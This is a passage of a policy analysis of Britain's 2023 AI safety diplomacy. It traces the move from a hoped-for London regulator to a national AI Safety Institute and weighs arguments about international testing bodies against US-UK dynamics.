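Over the summer the British plan moved towards testing. Ministers had originally presented the £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce as a way to help Britain adopt safe AI. On 7 September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge "its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI", according to a statement published by UK Parliament. In the same week, the government published its aims for the summit. One was to agree a process for international collaboration, including "how best to support national and international frameworks" (wording from a later ministerial statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2023). This aim committed Britain to supporting international arrangements but did not specify any.

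On 22 September the deputy prime minister said the government's ambition was for the taskforce to become "a permanent institutional structure, with an international offer" (Dowden, 2023, *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*). He described the taskforce as the first body in the world to develop the capacity for safe external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. His statement was the first in the sequence to attach an international role to a particular organisation.

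Dowden did not invite other governments to fund the taskforce, staff it or help direct it, so it remained a British organisation. The Associated Press, in a story carried by The Independent, took him to mean that the taskforce could develop expertise to offer abroad. This is close to the common testing centre, where one state pays for the work and others use the results. But in his next sentence Dowden said that building "this capacity in liberal, democratic countries" was important, and the plural suggests several national testers instead of one British one. He also admitted that governments might not yet know "the fora" in which to settle how to contain AI's risks, so the British position may have been unfinished.

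Donelan spoke three days later at Bletchley Park. She expected the summit to produce "some sort of agreement across nations", as well as an agreement with companies about "responsible capability scaling". She compared this to a smoke alarm. Companies would look for risks as their models became more capable, and would know in advance at what level they had to respond and how. LBC's *Tech Secretary hoping for agreement over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’ at summit* (2023), which carried Press Association copy, twice called this a treaty, but the word does not appear in the remarks it quoted. Her prediction was fairly accurate. In November governments agreed a declaration and, with companies, a statement on testing, and neither was binding. The word "treaty" was a journalist's paraphrase, and it wrongly suggests that Britain retreated again between September and the summit.

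Donelan also reportedly said that the government did not want to set up a global AI regulator at the summit. The evidence is weak because Sumability's *UK Seeks International Cooperation, Not Regulation, at Upcoming AI Summit* is an undated summary in five bullet points, with no direct quotation and no link to an original outlet. It refers to the Frontier AI Taskforce, a name that dates from 7 September, and to a summit still to come, so she probably made the remark in the eight weeks before Bletchley. Even if the summary is accurate, she may have been ruling out a regulator only for this summit. The denial is plausible mainly because a colleague soon made a similar one, and in that case the speaker's post and the date are known.

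### October: the institute turns out to be British

That colleague, Clifford, wrote in a public post on 3 October, four weeks before the summit, that the aim was not "a single new international institution". This is the clearest on-the-record British statement of 2023 about an international body.

In June, Clifford had told TalkTV that governments needed to regulate AI systems "on a global scale" because he did not think national regulation was enough, the Manila Bulletin reported. That remark is compatible with his later post, which ruled out one form of global regulation but did not reject the goal. In August, Trager and colleagues had proposed combining global standards with national enforcement, although their scheme included a new international organisation. Clifford's post also left room for a British body that worked for other countries, since such a body would be neither single nor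 international in the sense of belonging to several states.

A draft agenda for the summit, leaked the same month, referred to an "AI Safety Institute". That name could describe either a national or an international body. Together with Clifford's post, the draft suggests that officials had settled on a national institute before Sunak announced it. But a draft shows only what its writers were considering, and ministers may not yet have agreed.

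In mid-October, the British government was still asking other states to take part in a shared scientific assessment, even as it prepared to keep model testing under British control. Fortune (2023) described a proposal, in papers accompanying a leaked draft of the summit communiqué, for a panel of academics from different countries to write an annual "state of the science" report on AI safety. Countries at the summit would nominate their own experts.

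Sunak made both plans public on 26 October. Webjosh's *Rishi Sunak calls for joint global stand on AI safety*, a repost of a news report, says he promised to ask governments for a global expert panel inspired by the IPCC and announced an AI Safety Institute that would work with companies to check systems before release. He also said that Britain was not "in a rush to regulate". In June he had told broadcasters that the ability to put regulation in place quickly made Britain a natural leader. This is the clearest change in his own words over the period, and the evidence for it doesn't rely on unnamed sources. Whatever he had meant by the home of global AI safety regulation, by October Britain was offering to host the testing that regulators might one day need.

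During the summit, Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, confirmed that the government planned no AI legislation in the coming session of Parliament, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). Without an AI law of its own, Britain would have struggled to persuade other countries to accept AI rules from London.

### November: the hope for a testing hub

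The government still used the word "global" after its aim changed. In a speech the week after the announcement (UK Government, *Secretary of State speech to AI Fringe*), Donelan said ministers wanted "to take the work of our Taskforce to the world" through an institute based in the UK. In the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Sunak promised the institute would "act as a global hub on AI safety". Neither statement gave other governments a say in how the institute worked.

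Some officials had apparently wanted more than this. The Guardian reported from the summit that they had hoped other countries would agree to strengthen the British taskforce so that it could test new models from around the world before their release. British staff would still have done the work, but other governments would have recognised the taskforce as the shared centre where developers should bring their models. Instead, the United States used the summit to announce its own institute.

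The report matters because it describes a specific arrangement and suggests what Dowden's "international offer" might have meant in practice. But it is a single sentence about "some" officials, with no names or number. It does not say whether Sunak shared their hope, whether Britain ever put the request to another government, or when the officials gave up.

A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had given notice of its institute months earlier. If so, anyone in London who knew of the American plan should have stopped expecting a sole testing centre well before November. The officials who still hoped for one may not have known of the plan, or they may have thought that a British hub could handle the rest of the world's models alongside an American one. Or the Bloomberg source may have exaggerated how much warning Britain had, since both governments were keen that day to deny any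 tension.

Sunak presented the American announcement as a success. At his closing press conference, he said the Americans expected to work closely with Britain, and "that was what we wanted to achieve at this summit". Donelan took the same position on 13 November at a Brookings Institution event in Washington, published as *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023). She called the British institute the next evolution of the taskforce, said it would work "in lockstep" with the American one, and declined to discuss failures because she did not believe there had been any. These statements are good evidence of British policy in November but much weaker evidence of policy in June, because politicians who have just hosted a summit tend to describe its outcome as what they had planned.

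### Three readings of the record

Sunak may have had a real plan for an international regulator in London and dropped it. This would explain why several outlets reported similar ideas within a week, why a minister was already making the case for hosting it in Britain, and why Clifford felt the need to rule out a new institution publicly. It would also fit the hopes of Darren Jones, the Labour MP who then chaired the business select committee. According to The Guardian, Jones had urged Sunak in May to promote Britain as a potential host for an agency like the IAEA. He wanted a global institution, and Bletchley disappointed him. But Jones was in opposition, so his hopes are evidence of what an informed politician thought possible, not of what the government was preparing.

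The statements and leaks of 2023 contain no budget, draft mandate, formal proposal to another government or similar evidence of a plan for a London regulator. A real plan usually leaves such evidence. Even the Times story, the best source for the plan, described it as one idea among several. Officials who spoke to The Guardian on 31 May had dismissed a new organisation before the supposed plan appeared in print. If Sunak abandoned a plan, he had held it for only a few days or weeks.

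Another reading is that the government wanted something global in Britain and asked for less as it learned what other states would accept. A London authority would have required them to submit to it. The testing hub would have required them only to recognise it, and the institute that Sunak launched required nothing from them. This reading explains the shift to less demanding proposals, the continued use of the word "global" and the hopes of the officials in The Guardian's November report, none of which makes much sense if Britain dropped the subject after June. It also explains why Dowden spoke of an offer.

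The view that Britain first sought a London regulator and then settled for a hub is hard to support, because no public statement by Sunak or Biden shows that Britain asked for a regulator. Bloomberg later reported that Sunak sought Biden's support in June for hosting the summit. The change in Britain's aim also looks more orderly in hindsight than it did at the time. Officials held both modest and ambitious views in the same week at the start of June, and the hub may have been one faction's idea throughout rather than the government's fallback.

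It is also possible that the press made too much of a slogan. The on-the-record evidence fits this explanation almost perfectly. From June to November, Sunak and his ministers promised a summit, cooperation and a stronger British taskforce, and they delivered all three. The word "regulator" came from journalists and unnamed sources, as did "treaty" in September. The transcripts alone show a change of emphasis from regulation to testing, but they don't show that the government abandoned a plan for an institution.

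This reading understates Downing Street's responsibility, however. A minister did recommend Britain as a site, and Downing Street itself wrote the "geographical home" line and sent it out in advance. If the government disliked the talk of a London regulator, it could have corrected it in June, but the first firm denial on the record came from Clifford in October. If the press overstated the slogan, the government seems to have been content with the overstatement for almost four months. A misunderstood slogan also does not explain the testing hub, which The Guardian described as something officials had hoped for and failed to get.

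Most likely, people around Sunak floated the idea of a London regulator, the press made it sound more substantial than it was, and no one developed it. There is even less evidence for a CERN-style laboratory. The testing hub fits the idea of a scaled-down bid much better, because it matches both Dowden's speech and the institute that followed, but the only direct evidence for it is one unattributed report.

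If Britain never formally proposed a regulator, American resistance or Chinese rivalry cannot have defeated the proposal, though the expectation of either might have stopped officials from making it. The hub, by contrast, depended on other governments agreeing to let a British organisation test their companies' models, and most of the companies that mattered were American.

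## The view that national institutes were the right first step

The summit's organisers argued that governments in 2023 understood frontier models too poorly to regulate them, so the most useful first step was to build a public team that could test the models. They did not think they had settled for less than an international body. They made their case in Sunak's speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, in the command paper (a policy document that ministers lay before Parliament) that launched the institute a week later, and in the evidence that Matt Clifford and Emran Mian gave to MPs on 8 November. Clifford had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, and Mian was the senior civil servant responsible for digital technologies.

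Clifford told MPs that OpenAI finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022 and then tested it for six months, mostly in-house (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 8 November 2023). He thought this was responsible but did not expect the same patience again. In his view, OpenAI had been the only significant company with such a chatbot in 2022, but by late 2023 it would face strong commercial pressure to release its next model early. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. Clifford expected models in 2024 to receive 10 to 100 times that investment, or $600 million to $6 billion each, and he thought nobody, including the developers, could predict what they would be able to do.

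The organisers therefore had a deadline. A government that wanted an independent check on the 2024 models needed testers, computers and access within months, and Britain already had a taskforce with £100 million. If the alternative was an international team that would start work after the models were on sale, a national team was plainly better. People who accept this argument can still favour an international body later. Clifford's post of 3 October had ruled out only "a single new international institution" as the aim of the summit.

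But Sunak and his officials rarely compared their institute with an international body. They mostly argued against letting companies test their own models, which Sunak likened to letting pupils mark their own homework. Some of their reasons for a national institute are much weaker as arguments against an international one.

### Secrets that only governments hold

To judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen, a tester has to know which steps are difficult and what the published literature leaves out. The test questions are also sensitive, because they reveal what the government thinks an attacker still needs to learn. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) concluded that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. Clifford told MPs that companies lacked knowledge of the most extreme biological and cyber threats. The taskforce, by contrast,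 had the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, on its advisory board.

Testers can also reveal secrets, because a company receives any sensitive question they type into its model. Clifford said Britain's agreements therefore included "logging-free access", which meant the testers' inputs would not be used in any future version of the model. With an international team, people from many governments would also have seen the questions.

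But international inspectorates have handled confidential material for decades. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn at work. Its model agreement for comprehensive safeguards, from the early 1970s, also bars the agency from passing what it learns to other states, apart from specified information that it may give its governing board. A state can reject a particular inspector, and it can keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors read them without taking copies away.

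The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and weapons stocks under a 1993 convention, has even more detailed confidentiality rules. Under an annex to the convention, employees see only what their work requires and sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. The organisation must give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. A special commission hears disputes over leaks. When one member demands a short-notice inspection of another, the host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off its computers.

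Governments do not trust these protections completely. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it insisted that no samples taken in the United States be sent abroad for analysis. But the United States still joined, and foreign inspectors have visited American plants ever since. An international organisation can therefore probably keep secrets well enough for states to admit its inspectors.

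The comparison is less helpful for weapons tests than it seems, because the IAEA and OPCW rules mainly protect the party under inspection. In AI, that party is the company, whose secrets include its model weights and training methods. Rules like the OPCW's would probably protect those secrets quite well, especially as Britain wasn't asking for full model weights. Clifford said the institute needed access only in the form the public would have.

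The secrets Sunak and Clifford had in mind are the tester's own. A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium without knowing how to design a warhead, but someone who tests an AI model for weapons risks needs to know roughly what a weapon-maker would ask and whether the model's answer is right. The IAEA faced a similar problem when it investigated Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and it brought in weapons specialists from the nuclear powers. An international testing body could have borrowed security-cleared staff in the same way.

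Alternatively, a national laboratory could have run the weapons questions and reported only a verdict. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on something similar between 1996 and 2002. Their instruments would measure a classified nuclear component behind an "information barrier" and display only whether it had passed, so that inspectors could confirm what it was without learning its design. The three never put the system into service, which suggests that such arrangements take a long time. Other governments would also have had to trust the laboratory's verdict without seeing the evidence.

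Biology is the organisers' best example. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created one, partly because it feared exposing security secrets and its companies' confidential information. If states could not agree on international inspection of biological laboratories and factories in peacetime, they were unlikely to share what they knew about how a chatbot might help a terrorist.

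But biology is only part of what the institute set out to test. Its planned work on safeguards, social effects and loss of control mostly requires skill and access to the model, and little or no classified knowledge. The UK government's command paper proposed involving academics and a geographically diverse panel of experts in assessing risks, and Mian wanted to do "as much of this as possible out in the open". Secrecy was therefore a good reason to keep the weapons tests and some of the cyber tests in national hands, but not the others.

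### Whether each country would want its own testers

A government that depends on foreign testers cannot easily tell whether they missed a risk specific to its own power grid, language or elections, and it will struggle to write good rules for a technology that none of its staff have examined. The command paper held that governments could develop effective policy only if they understood the technology better. On this view, a government learns by running the tests itself, so it loses much of the benefit if others run them.

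Mian added that the case for public research was stronger because the science of evaluation was new. If nobody yet knows how best to test a model, several teams using different methods may find mistakes that a single centre would repeat for years.

Other governments wanted their own capability. In the UK Government's launch announcement, Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, agreed "that governments should develop capabilities to test the safety of frontier AI systems" and promised that a Singaporean agency would work with the British institute to build them. The United States announced an institute of its own. The UK government's summary for Parliament described the summit's testing plan as one for "state-led evaluation". In a policy paper on that plan, the UK government (2023) promised to partner with other countries so that they could develop their own capability, which suggests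 it did not want them all to rely on Britain.

Very few people could do the institutes' work. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for 13 December, Donelan repeated a claim that the people who truly understood the most advanced models would fit into "one train carriage". She was explaining why the government had to hire experts with conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had agreed to sell his holdings in companies within its remit. But the same shortage is a strong argument for governments to pool their experts. If there are so few, 28 governments cannot each hire a competent team, and those that pay least will hire nobody.

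Funding a separate institute in each country would also be expensive. Britain had committed £100 million to the work over two financial years. If all 28 countries at Bletchley had spent as much, the total would have been £2.8 billion, much of it spent on examining the same few models. Nine companies joined the testing session, and Clifford said that the firms able to train models at the largest scale were all in the United States, London or China. Some repetition is useful as a check on the first result, but 28 checks are probably more than anyone needs.

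Clifford acknowledged the gap between what he crudely called "AI takers and AI makers", and said it had come up a lot at the summit. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, but none could realistically have built a rival to the British institute. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) pointed out that most of the world had no insight into what the leading laboratories were doing. Such countries could either use a shared body in which they had a vote or rely on whatever Britain and the United States chose to tell them. The phrase "depending on their circumstances" in the testing statement implied that many would not build anything.

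The richest governments founded institutes because they wanted national capability, but for most other governments the same wish is a reason to favour a shared institute.

### How long it takes to found an international body

Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Britain took part in the UN's work on AI but worried about relying on it for the next summit, because such processes "traditionally take a long time". Donelan objected to legislation on similar grounds, telling MPs in December that a British law took about a year on average and that the next models would arrive within six months. Officials in Brussels had told her that the EU's AI Office, which she regarded as their version of the institute, would not be fully functional for two or three years.

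Some earlier international bodies took years to set up, which supports the main argument for starting with national institutes. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, and governments needed almost three years to agree a statute and another nine months to bring it into force. CERN took longer. The IPCC was much quicker to set up because its two parent organisations already existed and it did not need a treaty.

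| Organisation | First political step | Formal start | Time taken | First main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953, Eisenhower's speech | July 1957, statute in force | 3 years 8 months | 1961, first safeguards system |
| CERN | June 1950, UNESCO's conference backs regional laboratories | September 1954, convention in force | 4 years 3 months | 1957, first accelerator |
| IPCC | May 1987, the World Meteorological Organization's congress calls for a coordinated assessment | November 1988, first session | 1 year 6 months | 1990, first assessment report |
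| UK AI Safety Institute | April 2023, ministers announce the taskforce | November 2023, launch | About 6 months | November 2023, demonstrations at the summit |

The British row slightly overstates how ready the institute was. Mian conceded that it was not "fully operational" on 8 November and that much of the work it had shown at Bletchley had not been peer reviewed. The starting dates are also a matter of choice. CERN took almost five years if counted from Louis de Broglie's proposal for a European laboratory in December 1949. But no reasonable choice of dates would bring the IAEA or CERN close to the five months between Sunak's announcement of the summit in June and its opening in November.

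The table leaves out the interim bodies that governments often set up while lawyers finish the treaty. Eleven governments signed an agreement for a provisional CERN council in February 1952, and that council chose the Geneva site and began designing accelerators long before the convention took effect. Governments moved faster on aviation. They met in Chicago in November 1944, agreed a convention in five weeks and had a provisional organisation operating by June 1945, almost two years before the permanent one, ICAO, replaced it. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), which viewed the Bletchley summit favourably, cited the international aviation safety process as an example of pragmatic institutional design.

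A summit can even found an international body directly. The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force at their Paris summit in July 1989. The task force published forty recommendations against money laundering the following April. It had no treaty and used a secretariat at the OECD, an economic organisation of rich countries. It was easier to start than an AI testing centre because in 1990 it had no inspectors and no secret technology to examine. But it shows that an international body can be set up without four years of negotiation.

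### The negotiations over access to models

On 8 November, almost five months after Sunak announced that three leading developers would give Britain early access to their models, Clifford told MPs that officials were still negotiating the agreements. He called them "hugely complex" because they touched on commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. The testing statement didn't guarantee access either, because it was non-binding and a company could, he said, "walk away from it tomorrow".

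One could read this as support for the organisers. If a single friendly government needed five months to reach terms with three companies, a body with dozens of members would have needed longer, because it would first have had to decide which members could see the results. Britain also had some access before it had settled the terms. According to Donelan, it had evaluated some existing models by December. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak welcomed the companies' promise to deepen that access.

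But the advantage goes to the first government that negotiates. If all 28 countries had founded institutes and each had sought access from the nine companies at the testing session, they would have needed 252 agreements, compared with nine for a common body. The companies could have reused one contract for most of the institutes, which would have reduced the work, but they might also have tired of the requests and dealt only with the governments that mattered to them, and a small country would have had little to bargain with.

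The speed argument is therefore strongest for a short period and a single country. It justified what Britain did before the 2024 models, and Britain's institute later tested some models before release. It gives no reason to keep negotiating country by country for years afterwards.

### What was feasible in five months

The people who led the preparations for the summit had roughly nine weeks. Sunak had offered on 7 June to host it, 147 days before it opened, but Clifford said when he gave evidence on 8 November that he had arrived in the technology ministry only about ten weeks earlier.

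Governments could not have founded a treaty organisation with inspectors in that time. They would have had to decide which models it covered, what it could demand of companies and who would pay, and then ratify the treaty. They could not have set up a joint laboratory either, for the same reasons and because it would also have needed a site and a great deal of computing power.

A scientific panel was feasible, at least in outline. The countries at Bletchley supported a chair, a secretariat and a group of nominated experts for the State of the Science report. With one more decision, they could have given this group a mandate beyond that report and asked officials to propose a budget before the Seoul summit. The panel would not have had the IPCC's full procedures by November 2023, but the IPCC also lacked its present procedures in November 1988.

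The common testing centre was the most feasible form of international body, because Britain had already built most of what the centre needed. Other governments would have had to recognise the British institute's tests and perhaps lend it some staff. Their agreement would have depended on politics, and a longer timetable might not have changed their decision.

Governments could also have started work on an international body without finishing it. The states that signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 set up a preparatory commission, which spent four years writing procedures and training inspectors before the OPCW opened. At Bletchley, governments could have added a sentence to the Declaration asking officials to report on options for a permanent body by the next summit, without committing anyone to the result. Five months was enough time to write that sentence, even with AI moving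 quickly, so lack of time cannot explain its absence. Governments may not have wanted it, or may not have been able to agree on it.

Chatham House held a similar view on the day Sunak announced the institute. It did not expect the summit to produce an international regulatory framework and thought one had never been likely, but it hoped the meeting would start a process that eventually led to some form of governance.

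### The lack of agreed rules

An inspector needs a rule to check against, and in October 2023 no international rule limited what AI developers could build or release. Sunak did not want to write one for Britain either. He asked how governments could make sensible laws about something they did not yet fully understand, and he called his refusal to rush to regulate "a point of principle", because Britain would always presume in favour of innovation. Bloomberg reported that at his closing press conference he again said governments needed to know what models could do before regulating them.

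His officials took the same position. The day before Clifford and Mian gave evidence to MPs, the King's Speech set out the government's legislation for the coming session and included no AI bill. Mian said the government had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed, and pointed to the Information Commissioner, who was already taking enforcement action under data protection law. Clifford thought the burden should fall on the few companies building unusually powerful models, so that small firms could use those models without testing them.

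The MPs on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were not satisfied. In its March white paper, the government had said it expected to place a legal duty on regulators to have regard to its AI principles, and the committee had recommended a narrow bill. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if no regulator needed its powers adjusted. In December, Donelan accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, but told the committee that rushing "will not help anybody".

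This view convincingly explains the lack of an international regulator, partly because Britain had no AI law of its own to point to. A regulator would also have had to choose its tests before anyone knew which ones worked, and governments find it hard to change a ratified treaty.

That reason applies only to bodies that enforce rules. Governments created the IPCC in 1988, and it completed its first assessment before they agreed the UN climate convention in 1992. The IAEA's statute took effect more than twelve years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires most countries to accept comprehensive safeguards. In the meantime, the agency promoted civil nuclear technology and inspected specific projects by agreement. If the problem in 2023 was a lack of knowledge, the obvious international response was a body to gather evidence.

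Britain's institute started with no rules to enforce and no power to block a release, and it depended on companies' consent. The organisers still thought it had a purpose. An international testing centre could have started on the same terms. Companies would have been harder to persuade, but the lack of rules would have been no greater an obstacle than it was for the British team.

A government that cites the lack of rules after choosing not to make any is also arguing somewhat in a circle. The EU was then finishing its AI Act, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit. These measures differed too much to serve as a common standard, so there was a real shortage of international rules, though it was partly a British choice.

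### Whether the first step led anywhere

National institutes can coexist with an international body, so the organisers' arguments for national capability, even if correct, do not show that an international body would have been a mistake. Countries with nuclear power stations have their own regulators and also belong to the IAEA. CERN's members kept their national physics laboratories. The group around Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt had wanted a permanent panel to work alongside safety institutes. The organisers also needed to argue that founding an international body in 2023 would have delayed or weakened the national ones, and they only hinted at this when they complained about slow UN processes.

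They could reply that officials' time is limited. A ministry with less than five months to prepare a summit might not have been able to negotiate a new body while also bringing China and the United States into one declaration, and if the negotiation had failed, the declaration might have been lost too. This is a serious point, and Clifford could fairly say that in the summer his team would probably have been satisfied just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. PoliticsHome's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, written from the organisers' side before the event, likewise aimed "to begin a conversation", not to resolve every question.

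Sunak said his "ultimate goal" was a more international approach in which partners worked together to make sure systems were safe before release. The command paper promised that the institute's evidence would "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance", and the policy paper on testing anticipated shared standards "in due course". Chatham House thought the institute might become the precursor of a body like the IPCC. But none of the British documents named such a body, set a date for considering one or specified what evidence would justify one.

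Without such a plan, starting with national institutes could easily have made an international body harder to create. Once a government has hired its own testers and negotiated its own access, it has staff and privileges to protect, and a common body would threaten both. The institutes could equally have built the trust and shared methods that a common body needs. In November 2023 there was no good way to tell which effect would be stronger.

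The critics also suspect that the argument was convenient, because national institutes gave Britain things that an international body might not have. Sunak said that leading the world in safe AI would attract jobs and investment, and according to the command paper, the institute would deepen "the UK's stake in this strategically important technology". In *Science and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan's speech at Guildhall*, Donelan tied the taskforce's work to a pledge that Britain would become the "intellectual and geographical home of AI". This was much easier to keep than Sunak's pledge in June, which had been to make Britain the home of global AI safety regulation.

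Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think-tank, wrote soon after the summit that its announcements would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes" two weeks earlier (Gill (2023), *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*). He also thought other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's claim to lead. His benchmark was late October, by which time the government had already lowered expectations. The same announcements look more modest when compared with the talk in June of a regulator based in London, or with the hope that other countries would adopt the taskforce as their testing hub.

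The suspicion is only partly fair, because the government had believed in building its own national team all along. It announced the taskforce in April, before anyone had reported a plan for a London regulator, and Clifford ruled out a new institution four weeks before the Americans announced their institute. Ministers only later suggested that this team was the natural first step of an international plan. Dowden was still speaking of "an international offer" in September, and if other governments had accepted a British testing hub in November, the same ministers would surely have presented that as the right first step instead.

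## The view that Washington would not hand over the testing of American models

Most of the leading AI developers in 2023 were American, so a testing centre in London could examine the most advanced models only if those companies agreed and the US government did not object. Some British officials hoped that other countries would use their taskforce as a testing hub. According to this explanation, that was never realistic because the United States would not have relied on a foreign agency to find out what its own companies had built.

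Washington could keep control of testing American models without refusing anything. Once it had its own testers, the companies would have to satisfy a home government that could compel them by law, and they would have little reason to treat a British institute as more than a second check. That makes the explanation hard to disprove, because almost any American initiative can count as a use of power. A more informative question is whether Washington objected to British officials testing American models or only wanted its own officials to test them too.

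### What Washington did from July to November 2023

On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to share information about risks with governments, and to protect their model weights. The fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), did not name a government tester, which left room for Britain's taskforce. The White House had consulted 20 governments, including Britain's, and wanted the commitments to support the British summit. But it presented Britain as one partner among several, alongside Japan, which was leading AI talks in the G7, and India, which chaired the Global Partnership on AI.

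The fact sheet also said that an executive order was on the way. This was three months before Sunak announced his institute, so the order cannot have been a reply to it.

President Biden signed the order on 30 October. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing the largest models (Federal Register, 2023). They had to disclose their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence. Until officials set a new threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the level that Trager and colleagues had proposed for licences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, a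 cluster of that size would take about 11.6 days to reach the threshold for models.

The order, issued two days before the summit, gave the US government a legal right to information that Britain could only request. But it did not require the companies to submit to government testing or stop them from giving their models to Britain, so it was a weaker claim to control than its timing might suggest.

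Its section on foreign policy fits the power explanation better. It instructed the Secretary of State to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those the American companies had made, and to develop common regulatory principles "for foreign nations". Another section called for rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. These rules would have let Washington monitor foreign developers without subjecting American developers to foreign examination, which a London hub would have allowed.

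Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute at the American embassy in London on 1 November. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, said she and Biden intended their domestic AI policies to be "a model for global policy". She may have meant only the policies on the government's own use of AI, which she had just been discussing. But her press secretary, Allen (2023), in *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen*, had already said the trip was meant to advance the administration's "global leadership" on AI. Harris did not mention the British institute, which Sunak had announced six days earlier. Stickings (2023), in *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, presented the American institute as an imitation of the British one.

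Harris also wanted AI safety to cover harms that people were already suffering, such as faked sexual images and wrongful imprisonment after a biased facial-recognition match, which went beyond the summit's focus on frontier models. Governments that disagree about which harms matter most have a good reason to run their own tests, whoever owns the AI companies.

At Bletchley the same day, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the institute to the other delegations and committed it to a formal partnership with the British one, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. It would be part of her department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. *At the Direction of President Biden* (US Department of Commerce, 2023) said the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most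 advanced AI models". Britain wanted to test those models, so the announcement ended any prospect of a single hub in London.

Even if Washington wanted to take over testing in November 2023, its new institute had few resources to do it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, Congress had not appropriated any money for the institute, and NIST had only about 20 people working on emerging technologies and responsible AI. Britain already had a funded team at work.

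CSIS saw the two institutes as complementary. It expected the American one to turn NIST's existing guidance on AI risk into practical steps that could support federal rules, and the British one to concentrate on research and share its findings with the world. This fairly describes their initial plans but understates the overlap, since both governments had promised to evaluate the most advanced models.

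### How much leverage Britain had

Google DeepMind was Britain's best asset. In his June speech, Sunak pointed out that Google had chosen to unite its whole AI division in Britain under Demis Hassabis. OpenAI and Anthropic had also recently set up European headquarters there, according to The Decoder's *UK government gains access to OpenAI and DeepMind's AI models*. All three laboratories had promised Britain access to their models. Britain had also dedicated £100 million to AI safety, which Sunak claimed was more than any other government had.

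None of this gave Britain much control. DeepMind belongs to an American company, which decides where to release its models. The money gave Britain a head start, but the United States could match it whenever Congress chose. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what kind of data the laboratories had promised to share. British officials were still negotiating the terms in November.

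Britain could have banned untested models from its market, but Sunak did not want an AI law, and the threat of a ban would have been weak anyway. A company could have launched its model everywhere else first. Britain would then have gone without the product while still facing much of the risk, because a model that helps someone make a virus can endanger people in Britain without being on sale there.

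Washington was negotiating with the European Union partly because the EU's market is much larger than Britain's. After Britain was left out of their talks in Sweden, critics told Bloomberg that leaving the EU had reduced British influence over AI, as it had over trade. *UK PM Sunak talks Ukraine with Biden, seeks to boost post-Brexit UK* (2023), an Agence France-Presse report carried by Alliance News, listed the US–EU work on an AI code of conduct among the "headwinds" facing Sunak. But these talks were about rules, and Britain was ahead on testing because the EU's AI Office did not yet exist.

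Doubts about Britain's access to models first arose in the spring of 2024, when Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had shared its models with the British institute before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The AI Safety Newsletter, summarising the report, added that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without any period for British tests. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* also concluded that three of the four major developers had failed to give the access Britain had requested.

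Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not meet separate demands in every jurisdiction and that Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute. If Politico was right, the only company that had given Britain what it asked for was the one based in London, and Meta, an American rival, openly preferred to deal with its own government. This is the best evidence for the power explanation, but it is more about the companies than the White House.

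This view has weaknesses, too. Politico relied on unnamed sources, and other anonymous sources have claimed that more companies were sharing models than it reported. Clark's objection was practical, and OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet signed access agreements with Washington either. *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they did so only in August 2024, when they promised the American institute access to new models before and after release. That spring, they may have been reluctant to give any government access to their models. Clegg's complaint about hoops is also a reason to have one common centre, though he presumably would not have wanted it in London.

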